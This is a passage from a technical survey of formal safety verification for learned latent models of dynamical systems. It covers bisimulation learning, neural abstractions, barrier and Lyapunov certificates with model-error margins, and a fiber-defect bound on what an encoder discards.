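If s leaves the class before t can follow, t may take further steps inside the class, but each must lower the rank, so the delay is finite. Because the number of successors has a fixed limit, "t has a successor" becomes a finite list of alternatives that the solver can check. That limit excludes programs that read in an arbitrary integer.

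The quotient also preserves claims that some path exists, which ordinary sound abstractions may not preserve. In one example, a program repeatedly subtracts one of two integers from the other. A single test, 2x − y ≤ 0, splits the unfinished states into two classes, and one class contains exactly the states from which the program may either stop or run forever.

### Benchmarks

Abate and colleagues tested their method on clock synchronization protocols, in which several devices keep their clocks close together. Finer time steps give the same protocol more states. The table compares their method with nuXmv, an established model checker, on a correct version of one protocol. Times are in seconds, with a limit of 500.

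| States | nuXmv: clocks stay close | nuXmv: clocks keep synchronizing | Bisimulation learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 2.5 million | 0.6 | 18.3 | 0.9 |
| 62.5 million | 13.3 | timeout | 2.4 |
| 250 million | 57.2 | timeout | 0.7 |

The learning time barely depends on the number of states, probably because a few linear inequalities describe the classes at any resolution. The method also works with unbounded integers. For one looping program, nuXmv took 77 seconds to check a formula on a version with 32,768 states and timed out on one with 131,072, while bisimulation learning took 0.4 seconds on the version with unbounded integers.

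The advantage is smaller for ordinary LTL formulas on unbounded programs, where nuXmv often finished in under 0.1 seconds, although it timed out on some formulas. For formulas about the existence of paths, the only available competitor was T2, which timed out on 17 of 93 formulas. Bisimulation learning timed out on one of the 22 programs, and T2 solved all four formulas for that program. In the LTL tests, bisimulation learning had taken about a second on the same program. This may be because the two sets of formulas used different propositions, and states in the same class must satisfy the same propositions.

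Some systems have no finite quotient of this kind, and for those systems the search may never end. The researchers also left out programs that use data structures or external libraries.

### Real-valued states

These experiments use integers, and real numbers cause a new difficulty. If x in the example can be any real number, starting values just below 6 can take arbitrarily many steps to finish. Each step lowers x by 6 − x, which can be arbitrarily close to zero, so no linear rank with a fixed minimum drop works.

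*Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (Coppola, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2025) avoids ranks by comparing trajectories step by step and tolerating an error in position. Each abstract state is a representative point with a set of original states around it. Every state in that set must move into the set around the next point, and must lie within a user-chosen tolerance of its representative. A safety proof must then show that the representatives stay at least that far from the unsafe region.

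Letting the tolerance vary from place to place reduces the number of abstract states needed. For the rule x → 2x on the interval from 1 to 16, a uniform tolerance of 0.5 requires 32 abstract states. If the tolerance can grow from 0.5 at x = 1 to 3 at x = 13, eight are enough.

The learner groups sample transitions into clusters and builds a cell around each cluster's center. It then enlarges the cells until each cell's successors fit inside the next cell, and the solver Z3 checks the result. If a cell would have to grow beyond its tolerance, the algorithm splits it and all the cells that lead to it. On one linear system, this produced 171 abstract states in about 17 seconds, compared with 400 in an older method's uniform grid. On another, with a tolerance of 0.1, it produced 1,431 states in 93 seconds, while an earlier method by Tazaki and colleagues produced only 491 states but took 148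 seconds.

All of these systems have two variables. Coppola and colleagues report that the solver takes up most of the running time and is usually fast only with fewer than six to eight variables and polynomials of degree below four.

### Replacing the dynamics by a network

Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, keep the original state space and simplify only the motion. They consider systems in continuous time, where f gives the velocity ẋ = f(x), and train a small ReLU network N to approximate f. A solver then proves that ‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in the domain, or returns a state where the error is larger. The abstract model is

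ẋ = N(x) + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε,

where the disturbance d can take any permitted value at any time. Every true trajectory is also a trajectory of this model, since one can set d = f(x) − N(x). If the model never enters the unsafe region, neither does the real system.

A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many regions, so tools for piecewise linear systems can analyze it. More neurons can make the model more accurate, but they also create more regions to analyze. For example, the line x − 1/8 approximates x² on the interval from 0 to 1 with an error of at most 1/8, and using two lines, one for each half of the interval, reduces the error to 1/32. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023) also considers networks that are constant on each region, which are simpler but less accurate.

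Abate and colleagues compared their method with Flow*, an established tool for nonlinear systems, on six safety problems over short time spans. Flow* was faster on a jet engine model (1.3 seconds against 215) and a steam governor (62 seconds against 219). On a third model, its error bounds grew too large for a proof, whereas the neural abstraction gave one in 308 seconds. Flow* couldn't handle the other three models, which have points where the slope of f is unbounded, while the neural method took 19 to 59 seconds on them. The networks had only 10 to 28 hidden neurons, and the researchers say that both the number of variables and network size limit the approach.

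### Certificates instead of abstractions

Some proofs use a certificate instead of a simplified model. A certificate is a function of the state whose values show that a specification holds. As Abate explains, one first states the conditions the certificate must satisfy and then searches for a function that meets them, often a neural network trained in the same kind of loop.

For the two-variable system, x1 + x2 is a certificate. The sum never increases, so every trajectory that starts with a sum below 0.8 stays out of the unsafe square. The sum also falls steadily outside the goal, which guarantees that these trajectories reach it. This proves the specification for the same 32% of the unit square as the sum encoder did, without a grid or latent labels.

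*Neural Model Checking* (2024) applies the idea to LTL requirements on computer hardware. A standard construction turns the negation of a formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the trace and enters a marked state infinitely often exactly when the trace violates the formula. The method trains a network whose output drops whenever the automaton enters a marked state and never rises otherwise. If the output is a natural number, it can drop only finitely often, so no run violates the formula. The solver only has to check one step of the system, the automaton and the network.

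A certificate proves one specification, and failing to find a certificate doesn't show that the specification is false. A bisimulation quotient takes more work to establish, but a model checker can then test many formulas on it, and any violation it finds also occurs in the original system.

### Sampled latent spaces and solver-checked abstractions

| Approach | What it requires | What researchers have tested |
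|---|---|---|
| Sampled latent grid | sample transitions, a Lipschitz constant and an error bound for the learned motion | up to 26 variables, with two or three independent ones |
| Bisimulation learning | exact transition rules and a limit on successors | up to 250 million states, or unbounded integers |
| Approximate bisimulation | exact equations, preferably low-degree polynomials | two real variables |
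| Neural abstraction | equations that the solver can handle | low-dimensional models in continuous time |

The robot's position accounts for two of its 26 variables and determines the other 24. The tests by Coppola and colleagues use two independent variables, so the sampled method's lead in dimension is smaller than it looks. Solver-based methods also avoid the assumptions about kernels and norms that weaken the robot's guarantee, but they need a formula for the system. For the robot, that formula would have to describe both the neural-network controller and how the walls determine each range reading.

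The robot's encoder would be another obstacle. To check a latent transition, the solver has to look for a state x in one cell whose successor f(x) has a latent value outside the predicted set. The formula contains the encoder twice, once for x and once for f(x). The encoder has 1,920 hidden units, so the two copies have 3,840. If these were ReLU units, each could be on or off, which gives up to 2³⁸⁴⁰ combinations. Many are impossible, but the solver has to rule them out. The actual encoder uses softplus, which replaces the on-off choices with exponentials and logarithms.

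*LLM2Cert* (2026) describes how the choice of verifier depends on the candidate's form. Solvers for nonlinear arithmetic suit explicit formulas, while neural candidates need methods that analyze activation regions or propagate bounds through the layers. Bound propagation could handle a larger encoder, but loose bounds would add arrows to the latent graph and leave more states unproved. Another option is to accept a statistical guarantee instead of a proof. Abate points to work by Rickard and colleagues that drops the solver and uses the training samples to give such a guarantee for a certificate.

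## Safety margins for an inexact latent model

Reed and colleagues' transition graph covers every cell a latent value could move to. Many learned latent models, including Vieira and colleagues' network, instead predict a single successor. When states that share a latent value move to different latent values, a single prediction is wrong for at least some of them. A proof can still succeed if the error has a known bound, and *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to convert that bound into a safety margin.

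### Forward and backward error

Lutkus and colleagues study systems whose controller receives only the latent value, so f here describes the system and its controller together. The latent model f_z predicts the next latent value. They use two measures of its error, which they call conjugacy errors.

The forward error is the smallest number γ for which

‖E(f(x)) − f_z(E(x))‖ ≤ γ for every x in the domain.

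It compares two latent values. One comes from letting the state move and then encoding it, and the other comes from encoding the state and then applying the latent model.

The backward error is the largest distance, in the original state space, between the true next state f(x) and the decoded prediction D(f_z(E(x))). The function D must pick, for each latent value z, one state that E maps to z, so that E(D(z)) = z. A trained decoder meets this condition only approximately.

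In the two-variable system with the encoder x1 + x2, a natural latent model is f_z(z) = 0.65z. States with latent value 1 move to states with latent values between 0.5 and 0.8, so the prediction of 0.65 is off by up to 0.15. No other fiber has a larger error, so the forward error is 0.15. For the backward error, let the decoder be D(z) = (z/2, z/2). The state (0, 1) moves to (0, 0.8), but the decoded prediction is (0.325, 0.325), which is 0.58 away from the true next state. The backward error is larger because it also includes the loss of information in the encoder.

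A small backward error guarantees a small forward error, since encoding two states a distance d apart gives latent values at most K·d apart, where K is the encoder's Lipschitz constant. The converse does not hold. From here on, γ is the forward error unless stated otherwise. Both errors can serve as training losses, but training minimizes the average error, while the proofs depend on the maximum.

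### Barrier functions

A latent barrier b is a function of the latent value whose non-negative region the latent system cannot leave. In discrete time, Lutkus and colleagues require

b(f_z(z)) ≥ (1 − α)·b(z), with 0 < α ≤ 1.

If b(z) is non-negative, it stays non-negative at every later step. If the region where b is non-negative also lies inside the latent safe set (the latent values whose whole fiber is safe), this proves □safe for the latent system without computing any trajectories.

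The rate α limits how fast b may fall inside the region and specifies how fast b must recover outside, where b is negative. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) uses the opposite sign convention and a barrier condition without a rate, which restricts the motion only on the boundary. This restriction is enough for an exact model. With an inexact one, an error can push the system slightly across the boundary, so the proof must also cover what happens there.

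To see how much an error costs, let L be the Lipschitz constant of b. The true next latent value is within γ of the prediction, so b can be lower there by at most Lγ:

b(E(f(x))) ≥ b(f_z(E(x))) − Lγ ≥ (1 − α)·b(E(x)) − Lγ.

Now suppose b(E(x)) ≥ −m for some margin m. The next value is then at least −(1 − α)m − Lγ. This is at least −m exactly when αm ≥ Lγ. With m = Lγ/α, the real system therefore never leaves the region where

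b(E(x)) ≥ −Lγ/α.

If this enlarged region still lies inside the latent safe set, every trajectory that starts in it is safe forever. Each step loses Lγ, but the losses don't accumulate because the latent model's pull back toward the region balances them.

For the two-variable system, whose latent unsafe region is [0.8, 1.2] and whose latent motion is f_z(z) = 0.65z, the barrier b(z) = 0.37 − z satisfies the barrier condition with α = 0.35. The margin is 0.15/0.35 ≈ 0.43, so the enlarged region runs from 0 to just under 0.8. This proves safety for almost the same 32% of the unit square as the exact latent motion did. The barrier 0.7 − z satisfies the same condition, but its enlarged region reaches 1.13 and overlaps the unsafe one, so it does not prove safety. With suitable c and α, barriers of the form c − z tolerate a model error of up to 0.28, but no more.

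A small α makes the margin much larger than the one-step loss. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) estimated the margin for learned encoders of a cartpole, a cart that has to balance a pole while staying on a track. The cartpole runs in continuous time, where the margin is also Lγ/α but α can exceed 1. For 30 encoders trained to retain the cart's position, the average margin was 0.345 at α = 4, on a barrier whose value cannot exceed 1. At α = 1, the same errors give an average margin of 1.38, which is above the barrier's maximum. When Mootz and colleagues also subtracted an allowance for what the encoder discards, some certifiable region remained for 3 of the 30 encoders at α = 1, for 29 at α = 4 and for all of them at α = 8. They calculated these figures from sampled states, so none of the encoders is certified.

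### Two vehicles

Lutkus and colleagues also tested the barrier result in continuous time on two cars moving in a plane. Each car's state consists of two position coordinates and a heading, so the full state has six numbers. One car drives straight at speed 1, and the controlled car must stay at least 4.5 units away from it. Lutkus and colleagues chose the encoder by hand instead of training it. It keeps three numbers, the two coordinates of the cars' relative position and the controlled car's heading.

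The latent model omits a disturbance that can change the controlled car's velocity by up to 1, so γ = 1. The barrier is the distance between the cars minus a chosen threshold. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 and its rate is 2, so the margin is 1/2. Enforcing a minimum distance of 5 in the latent model should therefore guarantee a minimum of 4.5 in the real system.

In the simulation, the disturbance always pushed the cars together, and a simple controller steered toward the other car's starting point. Without the barrier, this controller would have violated the required distance. A filter changed the controller's commands just enough to satisfy the barrier condition, and the car reached its target while keeping the required distance throughout.

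The example is easy for the encoder because the distance between the cars depends only on their relative position, which the encoder keeps. The latent model also receives the other car's heading as a fixed parameter, although the encoder discards it. The published equations divide by the wheel radius, but a wheeled car's speed is proportional to the radius. Multiplying by the radius instead, with a radius of 0.02 and a wheel speed of at most 5, the controlled car could move at only about a tenth of the other car's speed. The margin calculation doesn't depend on this, but the barrier does, because the controlled car must be fast enough to get out of the way.

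### Lyapunov functions

A barrier can show that a system stays safe, but not that it gets anywhere. For that, one can use a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at a target value, positive elsewhere, and shrinks at every step:

V(f_z(z)) ≤ ρ·V(z), with 0 ≤ ρ < 1.

The latent system then approaches the target and stays near it. In temporal logic this is ◇□near, "eventually always near the target". Unlike a reach-avoid specification, it covers the time after arrival, but it doesn't rule out crossing an unsafe region on the way.

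The model error enters as before. If L is now the Lipschitz constant of V, then

V(E(f(x))) ≤ ρ·V(E(x)) + Lγ.

Applying this t times adds up to Lγ(1 + ρ + … + ρᵗ⁻¹), which never exceeds Lγ/(1 − ρ). The contribution of V's initial value shrinks toward zero, but this sum does not. The real system therefore approaches the set where V ≤ Lγ/(1 − ρ), which may be much larger than the target. Proving that the system reaches a goal region and stays there requires a slightly larger set of this kind to fit inside the latent goal.

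In the two-variable system, V(z) = z works with ρ = 0.65 and L = 1. The limit is 0.15/0.35 ≈ 0.43, which is too large to prove that trajectories reach the latent goal [0, 0.2]. However, the error is 0.15z, so it equals 0.15 only at z = 1. Once a trajectory's latent value is below 0.44, the error is at most 0.066, and applying the result again gives a limit of 0.19, which is inside the goal. A proof that uses a single worst-case γ for the whole domain can therefore fail where one that uses a local γ would succeed.

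### The cartpole experiment

Lutkus and colleagues applied the stability result to a cartpole with four state variables (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed). They trained a latent model and an encoder with two latent coordinates, then computed a controller from the model using a standard method from control theory. They then trained a Lyapunov function for the latent model under this controller. The training losses compared predictions over up to 15 steps of 0.02 seconds each, and the researchers found these multi-step losses essential for a small one-step error.

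They estimated L = 25.60, γ = 0.0183 and ρ = 0.85, and reported the resulting limit Lγ/(1 − ρ) as 3.13. The largest set of the form V ≤ c that fitted in the domain had c = 6.71. If the estimates are right, any trajectory that starts in the set V ≤ 6.71 ends up in or near the set V ≤ 3.13.

Measuring the effect of the model error on V directly, instead of bounding it by Lγ, lowered the limit to 1.93. Lγ is pessimistic because it multiplies the steepest slope of V by the largest model error, and the two may occur in different places. Simulated trajectories converged from a larger set of starts and came closer to the target than either figure implied.

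The cartpole experiment is not a proof, because Lutkus and colleagues checked the Lyapunov condition and the model error only on grids of points, and approximated the domain with simulated trajectories. They say in a footnote that the experiment only shows how one would apply the theorem if its conditions had been verified. They also found it hard to make the latent model accurate over a large domain, but a small domain leaves only a small set of certified starting states.

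### Error growth over a fixed number of steps

Barrier and Lyapunov functions each prove one kind of property. For other formulas, such as "visit A and then B within 20 steps", one can run the latent model forward and bound its distance from the real system.

Let ẑ(t) be the latent model's prediction after t steps, starting from the correct latent value, and let e(t) be its distance from E(x(t)). Let λ be the Lipschitz constant of f_z. In each step, the model makes a new error of at most γ, and it multiplies the existing error by at most λ:

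e(t + 1) ≤ γ + λ·e(t), and so e(t) ≤ γ(1 + λ + … + λᵗ⁻¹).

For the cartpole, where γ is 0.0183, the bound depends heavily on λ. Lutkus and colleagues don't report a value for λ, so the values below are illustrative.

| Steps | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 1.05 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.92 | 21 |

One of the training losses pushes each latent coordinate toward a typical size of about 1. At λ = 1.1, the possible error would therefore be as large as the latent values themselves after only 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds.

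To check a formula, we shrink each latent region at step t by the bound on e(t). A predicted value counts as "goal" only if every latent value within that distance is in the latent goal, and as "clear" only if every such value is outside the unsafe region. If the prediction satisfies the formula with these stricter labels, the real trajectory satisfies the original formula. If the starting value is uncertain by r, for instance because the proof has to cover a whole cell, the bound increases by λᵗ·r.

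In the two-variable system, λ = 0.65. With γ = 0.15, the possible error after two steps is 0.25, so shrinking the latent goal [0, 0.2] by that margin leaves it empty. But a trajectory that starts at latent value 0.3 never rises above 0.3, and in that range γ is only 0.045. After three steps, the predicted value is 0.08 and the possible error is 0.09, so the true latent value is at most 0.18 and the state is in the goal.

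When λ is less than 1, the error never exceeds γ/(1 − λ), and the same method handles formulas with no time limit. When λ is 1 or more, the error bound keeps growing over time. A barrier can still work because it depends only on the value of b, which may stay above its limit on two trajectories even as they drift far apart.

### Approximate bisimulation and tightened formulas

The idea of accepting a bounded error and compensating for it in the specification predates learned encoders. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, gave a general definition of approximate bisimulation, the kind of relation that Coppola and colleagues later used. With precision δ, the observed outputs of related states may differ by up to δ, but every move of either system must be matched by a move of the other that keeps the two states related. Every trajectory of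 one system is then matched by a trajectory of the other that always stays within δ of it. If the model never comes within δ of the unsafe region, the original system is safe.

For a latent model with λ < 1, we can relate each state x to all latent values within γ/(1 − λ) of E(x). After one step, the distance between the latent value and the encoded state is at most γ + λγ/(1 − λ) = γ/(1 − λ), so the relation still holds. This relation is an approximate bisimulation whose observed outputs are latent values.

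Girard and Pappas find δ with a bisimulation function, a function of both systems' states that is never smaller than the distance between their outputs and doesn't increase as the systems evolve together. Its initial value therefore bounds the distance at all later times. For linear systems, standard equations from control theory provide such functions.

Girard and Pappas tried this on a linear system with 100 variables, 94 of which belonged to stable motions that die out. A six-variable model that dropped all the stable motions was too imprecise to prove safety, but a ten-variable model that kept the slowest-fading ones succeeded. The whole calculation took about 4 seconds on a 700 MHz computer, compared with 51 seconds for computing the reachable states of the full system. They point out that the six-variable model might have been enough if the system had stayed further from the unsafe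 region, so safer systems can be compressed more.

Fainekos, Girard and Pappas (2007) extended the approach from safety to temporal formulas in *Hierarchical synthesis of hybrid controllers from temporal logic specifications*, and *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Dynamic Robots* gives a longer account. The real robot has inertia and can control only its acceleration, while the planner uses a simpler model whose velocity can change instantly. If the robot can accelerate hard enough, a tracking controller keeps it within δ = 2v of the plan, where v is the highest planned speed.

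The planner then works with a tightened formula. Fainekos and colleagues removed the negations from the formula, as Reed and colleagues later did, and shrank the region of every resulting proposition by δ. This makes goals smaller and obstacles effectively larger, because the area outside the obstacles shrinks. Fainekos and colleagues proved that if the plan satisfies the tightened formula and the robot stays within δ of the plan, the robot satisfies the original formula.

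The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. If the plan is in a shrunken region, the robot is in the full region because it stays within δ of the plan. For φ U ψ, the plan satisfies ψ at some time and φ at every earlier time, and by induction the robot does too, at the same times. In the paper's example, the robot had to visit three areas in order, return to a fourth and stay there while avoiding two of the others. With δ slightly above 1, the planner found a route on a graph of 40 cells.

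The robot and its plan move in the same plane, so δ is a physical distance, and the designer can see whether a gap between two obstacles is wide enough. In a learned latent space, the designer instead shrinks latent regions by a distance between latent values.

### Moving a barrier between two models

A fixed margin has to cover the worst mismatch that can ever occur. Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026), in *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*, let the margin vary with the current mismatch. They start with a barrier b₁ for a simple model and define a barrier for the real system as

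b₂(x) = b₁(Π(x)) − φ(V(Π(x), x)).

Here Π(x) is the simple model's state that best matches x. The simulation function V measures the remaining mismatch and has to fade as the two systems move together, and φ converts the mismatch into a margin. If V fades at rate c_V, the barrier may fall at rate c_b, and model errors contribute at most c_r·V, then a margin φ = c·V is large enough when

c·(c_V − c_b) ≥ c_r.

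The mismatch must therefore shrink faster than the barrier is allowed to decrease. The two systems can have different numbers of variables, so the simple model could in principle be a latent model.

Bousias and colleagues simulated a quadrotor among spherical obstacles. The simple model has only a position and a velocity and can accelerate in any direction. The quadrotor's original route collided with the obstacles, and the route corrected by b₂ avoided them all.

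However, the simulation doesn't test the margin. Π(x) is the quadrotor's position and velocity, so the mismatch V(Π(x), x) is always zero, and so is φ. The extra clearance around the obstacles comes from spheres that the researchers enlarged beforehand.

The theorem also has a gap. Its proof assumes that the simple model's barrier condition holds for every control input, but a barrier of this kind only guarantees that some suitable input exists. The real system has to be able to produce that input, and a quadrotor sometimes can't. Its thrust acts only along its own vertical axis, so a level quadrotor flying straight at an obstacle of the same height cannot brake until it has tilted. If this happens at the boundary b₂ = 0, the barrier value falls whatever the motors do. b₂ is therefore not a proven barrier for the quadrotor, although the collision-free run is encouraging. Bousias and colleagues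 leave to future work the task of learning V and the link between the two systems from data.

### Latent distance and distance between states

The stability result for the cartpole shows only that the latent value approaches the target's latent value, not that the cartpole itself approaches the target. Lutkus and colleagues explain that an encoder with fewer outputs than inputs has, at every state, directions in which a small movement leaves the latent value unchanged to first order. A state can therefore be far from the target and still have almost the same latent value. In their simulations, the cartpole continued toward the target while moving along the target's fiber, but the theory doesn't account for this.

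The effect can be large in practice. Mootz and colleagues also trained 30 cartpole encoders without requiring them to retain the cart's position. Some of the states the system visited near the center of the track had latent values less than 0.05 from those of visited states about 1.5 meters away. The track ends 2 meters from the center, so with these encoders a latent error of 0.05 can hide most of the distance to the edge.

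Shrinking latent regions remains sound in such cases because the latent labels already account for whole fibers, but the regions can be small. For example, if "near the target" means that all four cartpole variables are close to zero, the latent region for it may be very small or empty.

The discrete-time backward error does limit how far apart the successors of two states on the same fiber can be. If the error is at most β, the true next state is within β of the decoded prediction D(f_z(E(x))). Two states on the same fiber have the same prediction, so their successors are at most 2β apart. In the two-variable system, β = 0.58 allows a distance of up to 1.15, and the successors of (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 0.94 apart. The backward error can therefore be small only if one step of the system nearly erases the differences that the encoder discards.

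## What the encoder discards

The forward error γ compares latent values, so it does not measure changes in the state that leave the latent value unchanged. Mootz and colleagues constructed a system in which γ is zero and the latent barrier condition holds, yet the real state becomes more unsafe without limit. They also worked out which kinds of discarded information make this possible, and how large a safety margin the other kinds require.

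### An exact latent model that hides a failure

The system runs in continuous time and has two coordinates:

ẋ1 = u + c·x2, ẋ2 = x1 − a·x2.

Here u is the control input, a is the rate at which x2 decays on its own, and c sets how strongly x2 affects x1. The encoder keeps x1 and drops x2, so z = x1. The true safety function is h(x) = 1 − x1 − 0.5·x2.

Let c = 0, a = −1 and u = 0. Then x1 never changes, and when x1 = 0, the hidden coordinate grows as x2(t) = x2(0)·eᵗ. The table compares a run that starts at (0, 0) with one that starts at (0, 0.1).

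| Time | Latent value in both runs | h from (0, 0) | h from (0, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −1.7 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | −19 |

The latent model ż = u is exact, so γ = 0. The latent barrier b(z) = 1 − z stays at 1 in both runs and satisfies the barrier condition at any rate α. But no function of z can be a valid lower bound on h, because its value at z = 0 would have to lie below every number in the last column, and those numbers decrease without bound.

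A runtime monitor that uses only the latent values and inputs up to the present can't distinguish the two runs either. It receives the same data in both, so it must give the same answer, although one run is safe and the other isn't. This applies to a recurrent network, a check on the latent model's prediction error, and a threshold calibrated on latent signals. Distinguishing the runs requires changing what the encoder keeps or adding a measurement that bypasses it.

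The example is consistent with the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues. Every fiber contains unsafe states, so the latent safe set is empty and the theorem certifies nothing. The danger arises with methods that learn a safe region directly in latent space without checking the fibers. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe a physical version of the problem in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, where a robot arm had to lift a pan before the wax in it overheated. With only a color camera, which doesn't measure temperature, the arm failed in 17 of 20 trials.

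### Three conditions for the impossibility

The hidden coordinate in this example is unobservable and unstable, and it can lower h without limit. Removing any one of these properties makes some kind of safety guarantee possible.

If c is not zero, x2 affects the latent motion, and one can recover x2 as (ż − u)/c. As c shrinks, this estimate becomes more sensitive to errors in measuring ż. With c = 0.01, an error of 0.01 in ż shifts the estimate of x2 by 1 and the estimate of h by 0.5.

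If a is positive, x2 decays on its own and stays bounded as long as x1 does. The case a = 0 still fails, because a constant positive x1 then makes x2 grow at a constant rate.

To remove the last property, Mootz and colleagues replaced x2 in the safety function by tanh(x2), which never exceeds 1:

h(x) = 1 − x1 − 0.5·tanh(x2).

Now h is always at least 0.5 − x1, so b(z) = 0.5 − z is a valid lower bound and every state with z ≤ 0.5 is safe. The hidden coordinate still grows without limit and does not affect z, but it can lower h by only a limited amount.

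Kim and colleagues measure how much information a latent value carries about safety. Such a measure isn't enough on its own, because it doesn't account for whether the part the encoder discards grows or decays over time.

### The fiber defect

When h does have a lower limit on each fiber, the next step is to find out how low it can go. Choose a reference state x_z on every fiber that trajectories can reach. The fiber defect is the largest drop in h from that reference:

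D(z) = the largest value of h(x_z) − h(x) over all reachable states x with E(x) = z.

If the drop has no limit, the defect is infinite. States that are safer than the reference don't count, since they do no harm.

Mootz and colleagues calculated the defect for their system with c = 0 and u = 0, starting from x1 = 0.5 and x2 between −0.5 and 0.8. The latent value stays at 0.5 and the barrier 1 − z also stays at 0.5. For positive a, the hidden coordinate moves toward 0.5/a, so it never exceeds the larger of 0.8 and 0.5/a. With (0.5, 0) as the reference, where h = 0.5, this gives:

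| a | Upper limit of x2 | Fiber defect | Lower limit of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2.5 | −2 |
| 0 or less | none | infinite | none |

When a is below 0.5, the system can become unsafe even though its hidden coordinate is stable. The three conditions rule out every lower bound on h, but a system that doesn't meet them can still fail if the lower bound is negative.

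Choosing a different reference changes the defect but not the guaranteed value of h. At a = 0.8, the reference (0.5, 0.8) has h = 0.1 and a defect of zero, so the guaranteed value is again 0.1.

The same calculation works for the regions in a temporal formula. Each region r gets a function h_r that is non-negative exactly inside r. If h_r(x_z) is at least as large as the defect of h_r on the fiber of z, every reachable state on that fiber lies in r, so z can carry the label r. This is the earlier labeling rule, restricted to reachable states. The restriction matters because, at a = 0.8, the fiber of 0.5 contains unsafe states with x2 above 1, but no trajectory reaches them.

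Fibers differ from measurement uncertainty in that better sensors would reduce the uncertainty but leave the fibers unchanged. *From Points to Sets* (2026) handles measurement uncertainty by taking a bounded set of states that contains the true one, encoding the whole set and using the worst barrier value on it. With this method, a quadrotor carrying a hanging load passed through a gate without collision in five of five attempts, compared with one of five when the barrier used a single estimated state.

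### A lower bound on true safety

The main theorem of Mootz and colleagues combines the defect with the model-error margin Lγ/α from the previous section. It has three assumptions:

- The latent barrier b satisfies the barrier condition on the latent model, so b(E(x)) never drops below −Lγ/α if it starts above that value.
- The defect is at most some finite number Dmax on every reachable fiber.
- The barrier doesn't overstate safety at the reference states, so b(z) ≤ h(x_z).

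Let x be the state at any time and z its latent value. The definition of the defect gives h(x) ≥ h(x_z) − D(z). By the third assumption this is at least b(z) − D(z), and by the other two it is at least −Lγ/α − Dmax. Written as one line:

h(x) ≥ b(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Lγ/α + Dmax).

In the example with a = 0.8, the model error is zero, b is 0.5 and the defect is 0.4, so h is at least 0.1. The trajectory from x2 = 0.8 starts at exactly h = 0.1, so the bound can't be improved.

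The two margins cover different losses. Suppose safety depends only on a cart's position, and an encoder keeps the position but discards the velocity. The defect is then zero. But two carts at the same position, one moving left and the other right at 1 meter per second, have the same latent value, so any single prediction of the latent velocity is wrong by at least 1 meter per second for one of them. Discarding the velocity therefore raises γ.

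The theorem only limits how unsafe the system can get, because its lower bound is negative. To guarantee safety, one subtracts both margins from the barrier and requires the shifted function b − Lγ/α − Dmax to satisfy the barrier condition. By the earlier result on model error, the shifted function then never drops below −Lγ/α. Therefore b never drops below Dmax, so h ≥ b − D(z) ≥ 0.

The shifted function may fail the barrier condition even if b satisfies it. For example, with latent motion ż = 0.8 − z, b(z) = 1 − z and α = 1, the barrier changes at the rate 0.2 − b, which meets the original requirement of at least −b. After a shift by s, the rate must be at least s − b, which holds only for s up to 0.2. The system settles at z = 0.8, where b is 0.2, so a larger margin would require a controller that keeps z further from the boundary.

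### When the discarded coordinates contract

Finding the largest drop in h on every fiber may be as hard as analyzing the full system. Mootz and colleagues give a way to bound it from the dynamics. Write the state as (z, v), where v holds the discarded coordinates, and suppose that:

- v has length at most V at the start;
- for a fixed z, any two values of v approach each other at a rate of at least a > 0;
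- at v = 0, the speed of v is at most κ;
- h changes by at most M per unit of v.

The length of v then grows at a rate of at most κ − a‖v‖, so it never exceeds V + κ/a. Two reachable states on one fiber are at most twice that distance apart, which gives

Dmax ≤ 2M(V + κ/a).

The example with a = 0.8 has V = 0.8, κ = 0.5 and M = 0.5. The bound is 1.43, whereas the true defect is 0.4. The barrier is only 0.5, so a proof that used this bound would fail. The same inequality also implies that ‖v‖ never exceeds the larger of V and κ/a, here 0.8. Measured from the reference v = 0, h can therefore drop by at most 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.4, which equals the true defect.

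The lemma requires a single set of coordinates (z, v) for the whole region. Linear encoders provide one, but a general smooth encoder may provide such coordinates only locally. The transfer bound does not require global coordinates, and it holds even if the fibers are disconnected, because the defect covers every reachable state on the fiber.

### An exact test for linear systems

For a linear system ẋ = Ax + Bu with a linear encoder z = Cx, one can check in advance whether a certificate is possible. Let h(x) = w·x + constant. The test has three steps:

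1. Find the unobservable directions, which are the directions d with Cd = 0, CAd = 0, CA²d = 0 and so on.
2. Among these, find the ones that grow under ḋ = Ad.
3. Check that w·d = 0 for every growing direction.

The test works because the states x + d and x − d have the same latent value now and at all later times. A controller that acts on z gives both the same input, so the input cancels out of their difference, which evolves as ḋ = Ad. If d grows and w·d isn't zero, the two values of h move apart without limit, and one of them falls below any bound computed from z. If w·d is zero for all growing directions, only decaying hidden directions affect h, so the defect stays finite. The same holds for a controller with memory, because both states produce the same history of z.

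Mootz and colleagues prove both halves assuming that the observable part of the state and the set of starting states are bounded. The negative half also requires the starting states to include a small ball around some state whose trajectory doesn't become safer without limit. The theorem excludes unobservable directions that neither grow nor decay, such as an integrator, which a constant input can push arbitrarily far. Those need a separate check, and in practice the safety function shouldn't depend on any unobservable direction that doesn't decay.

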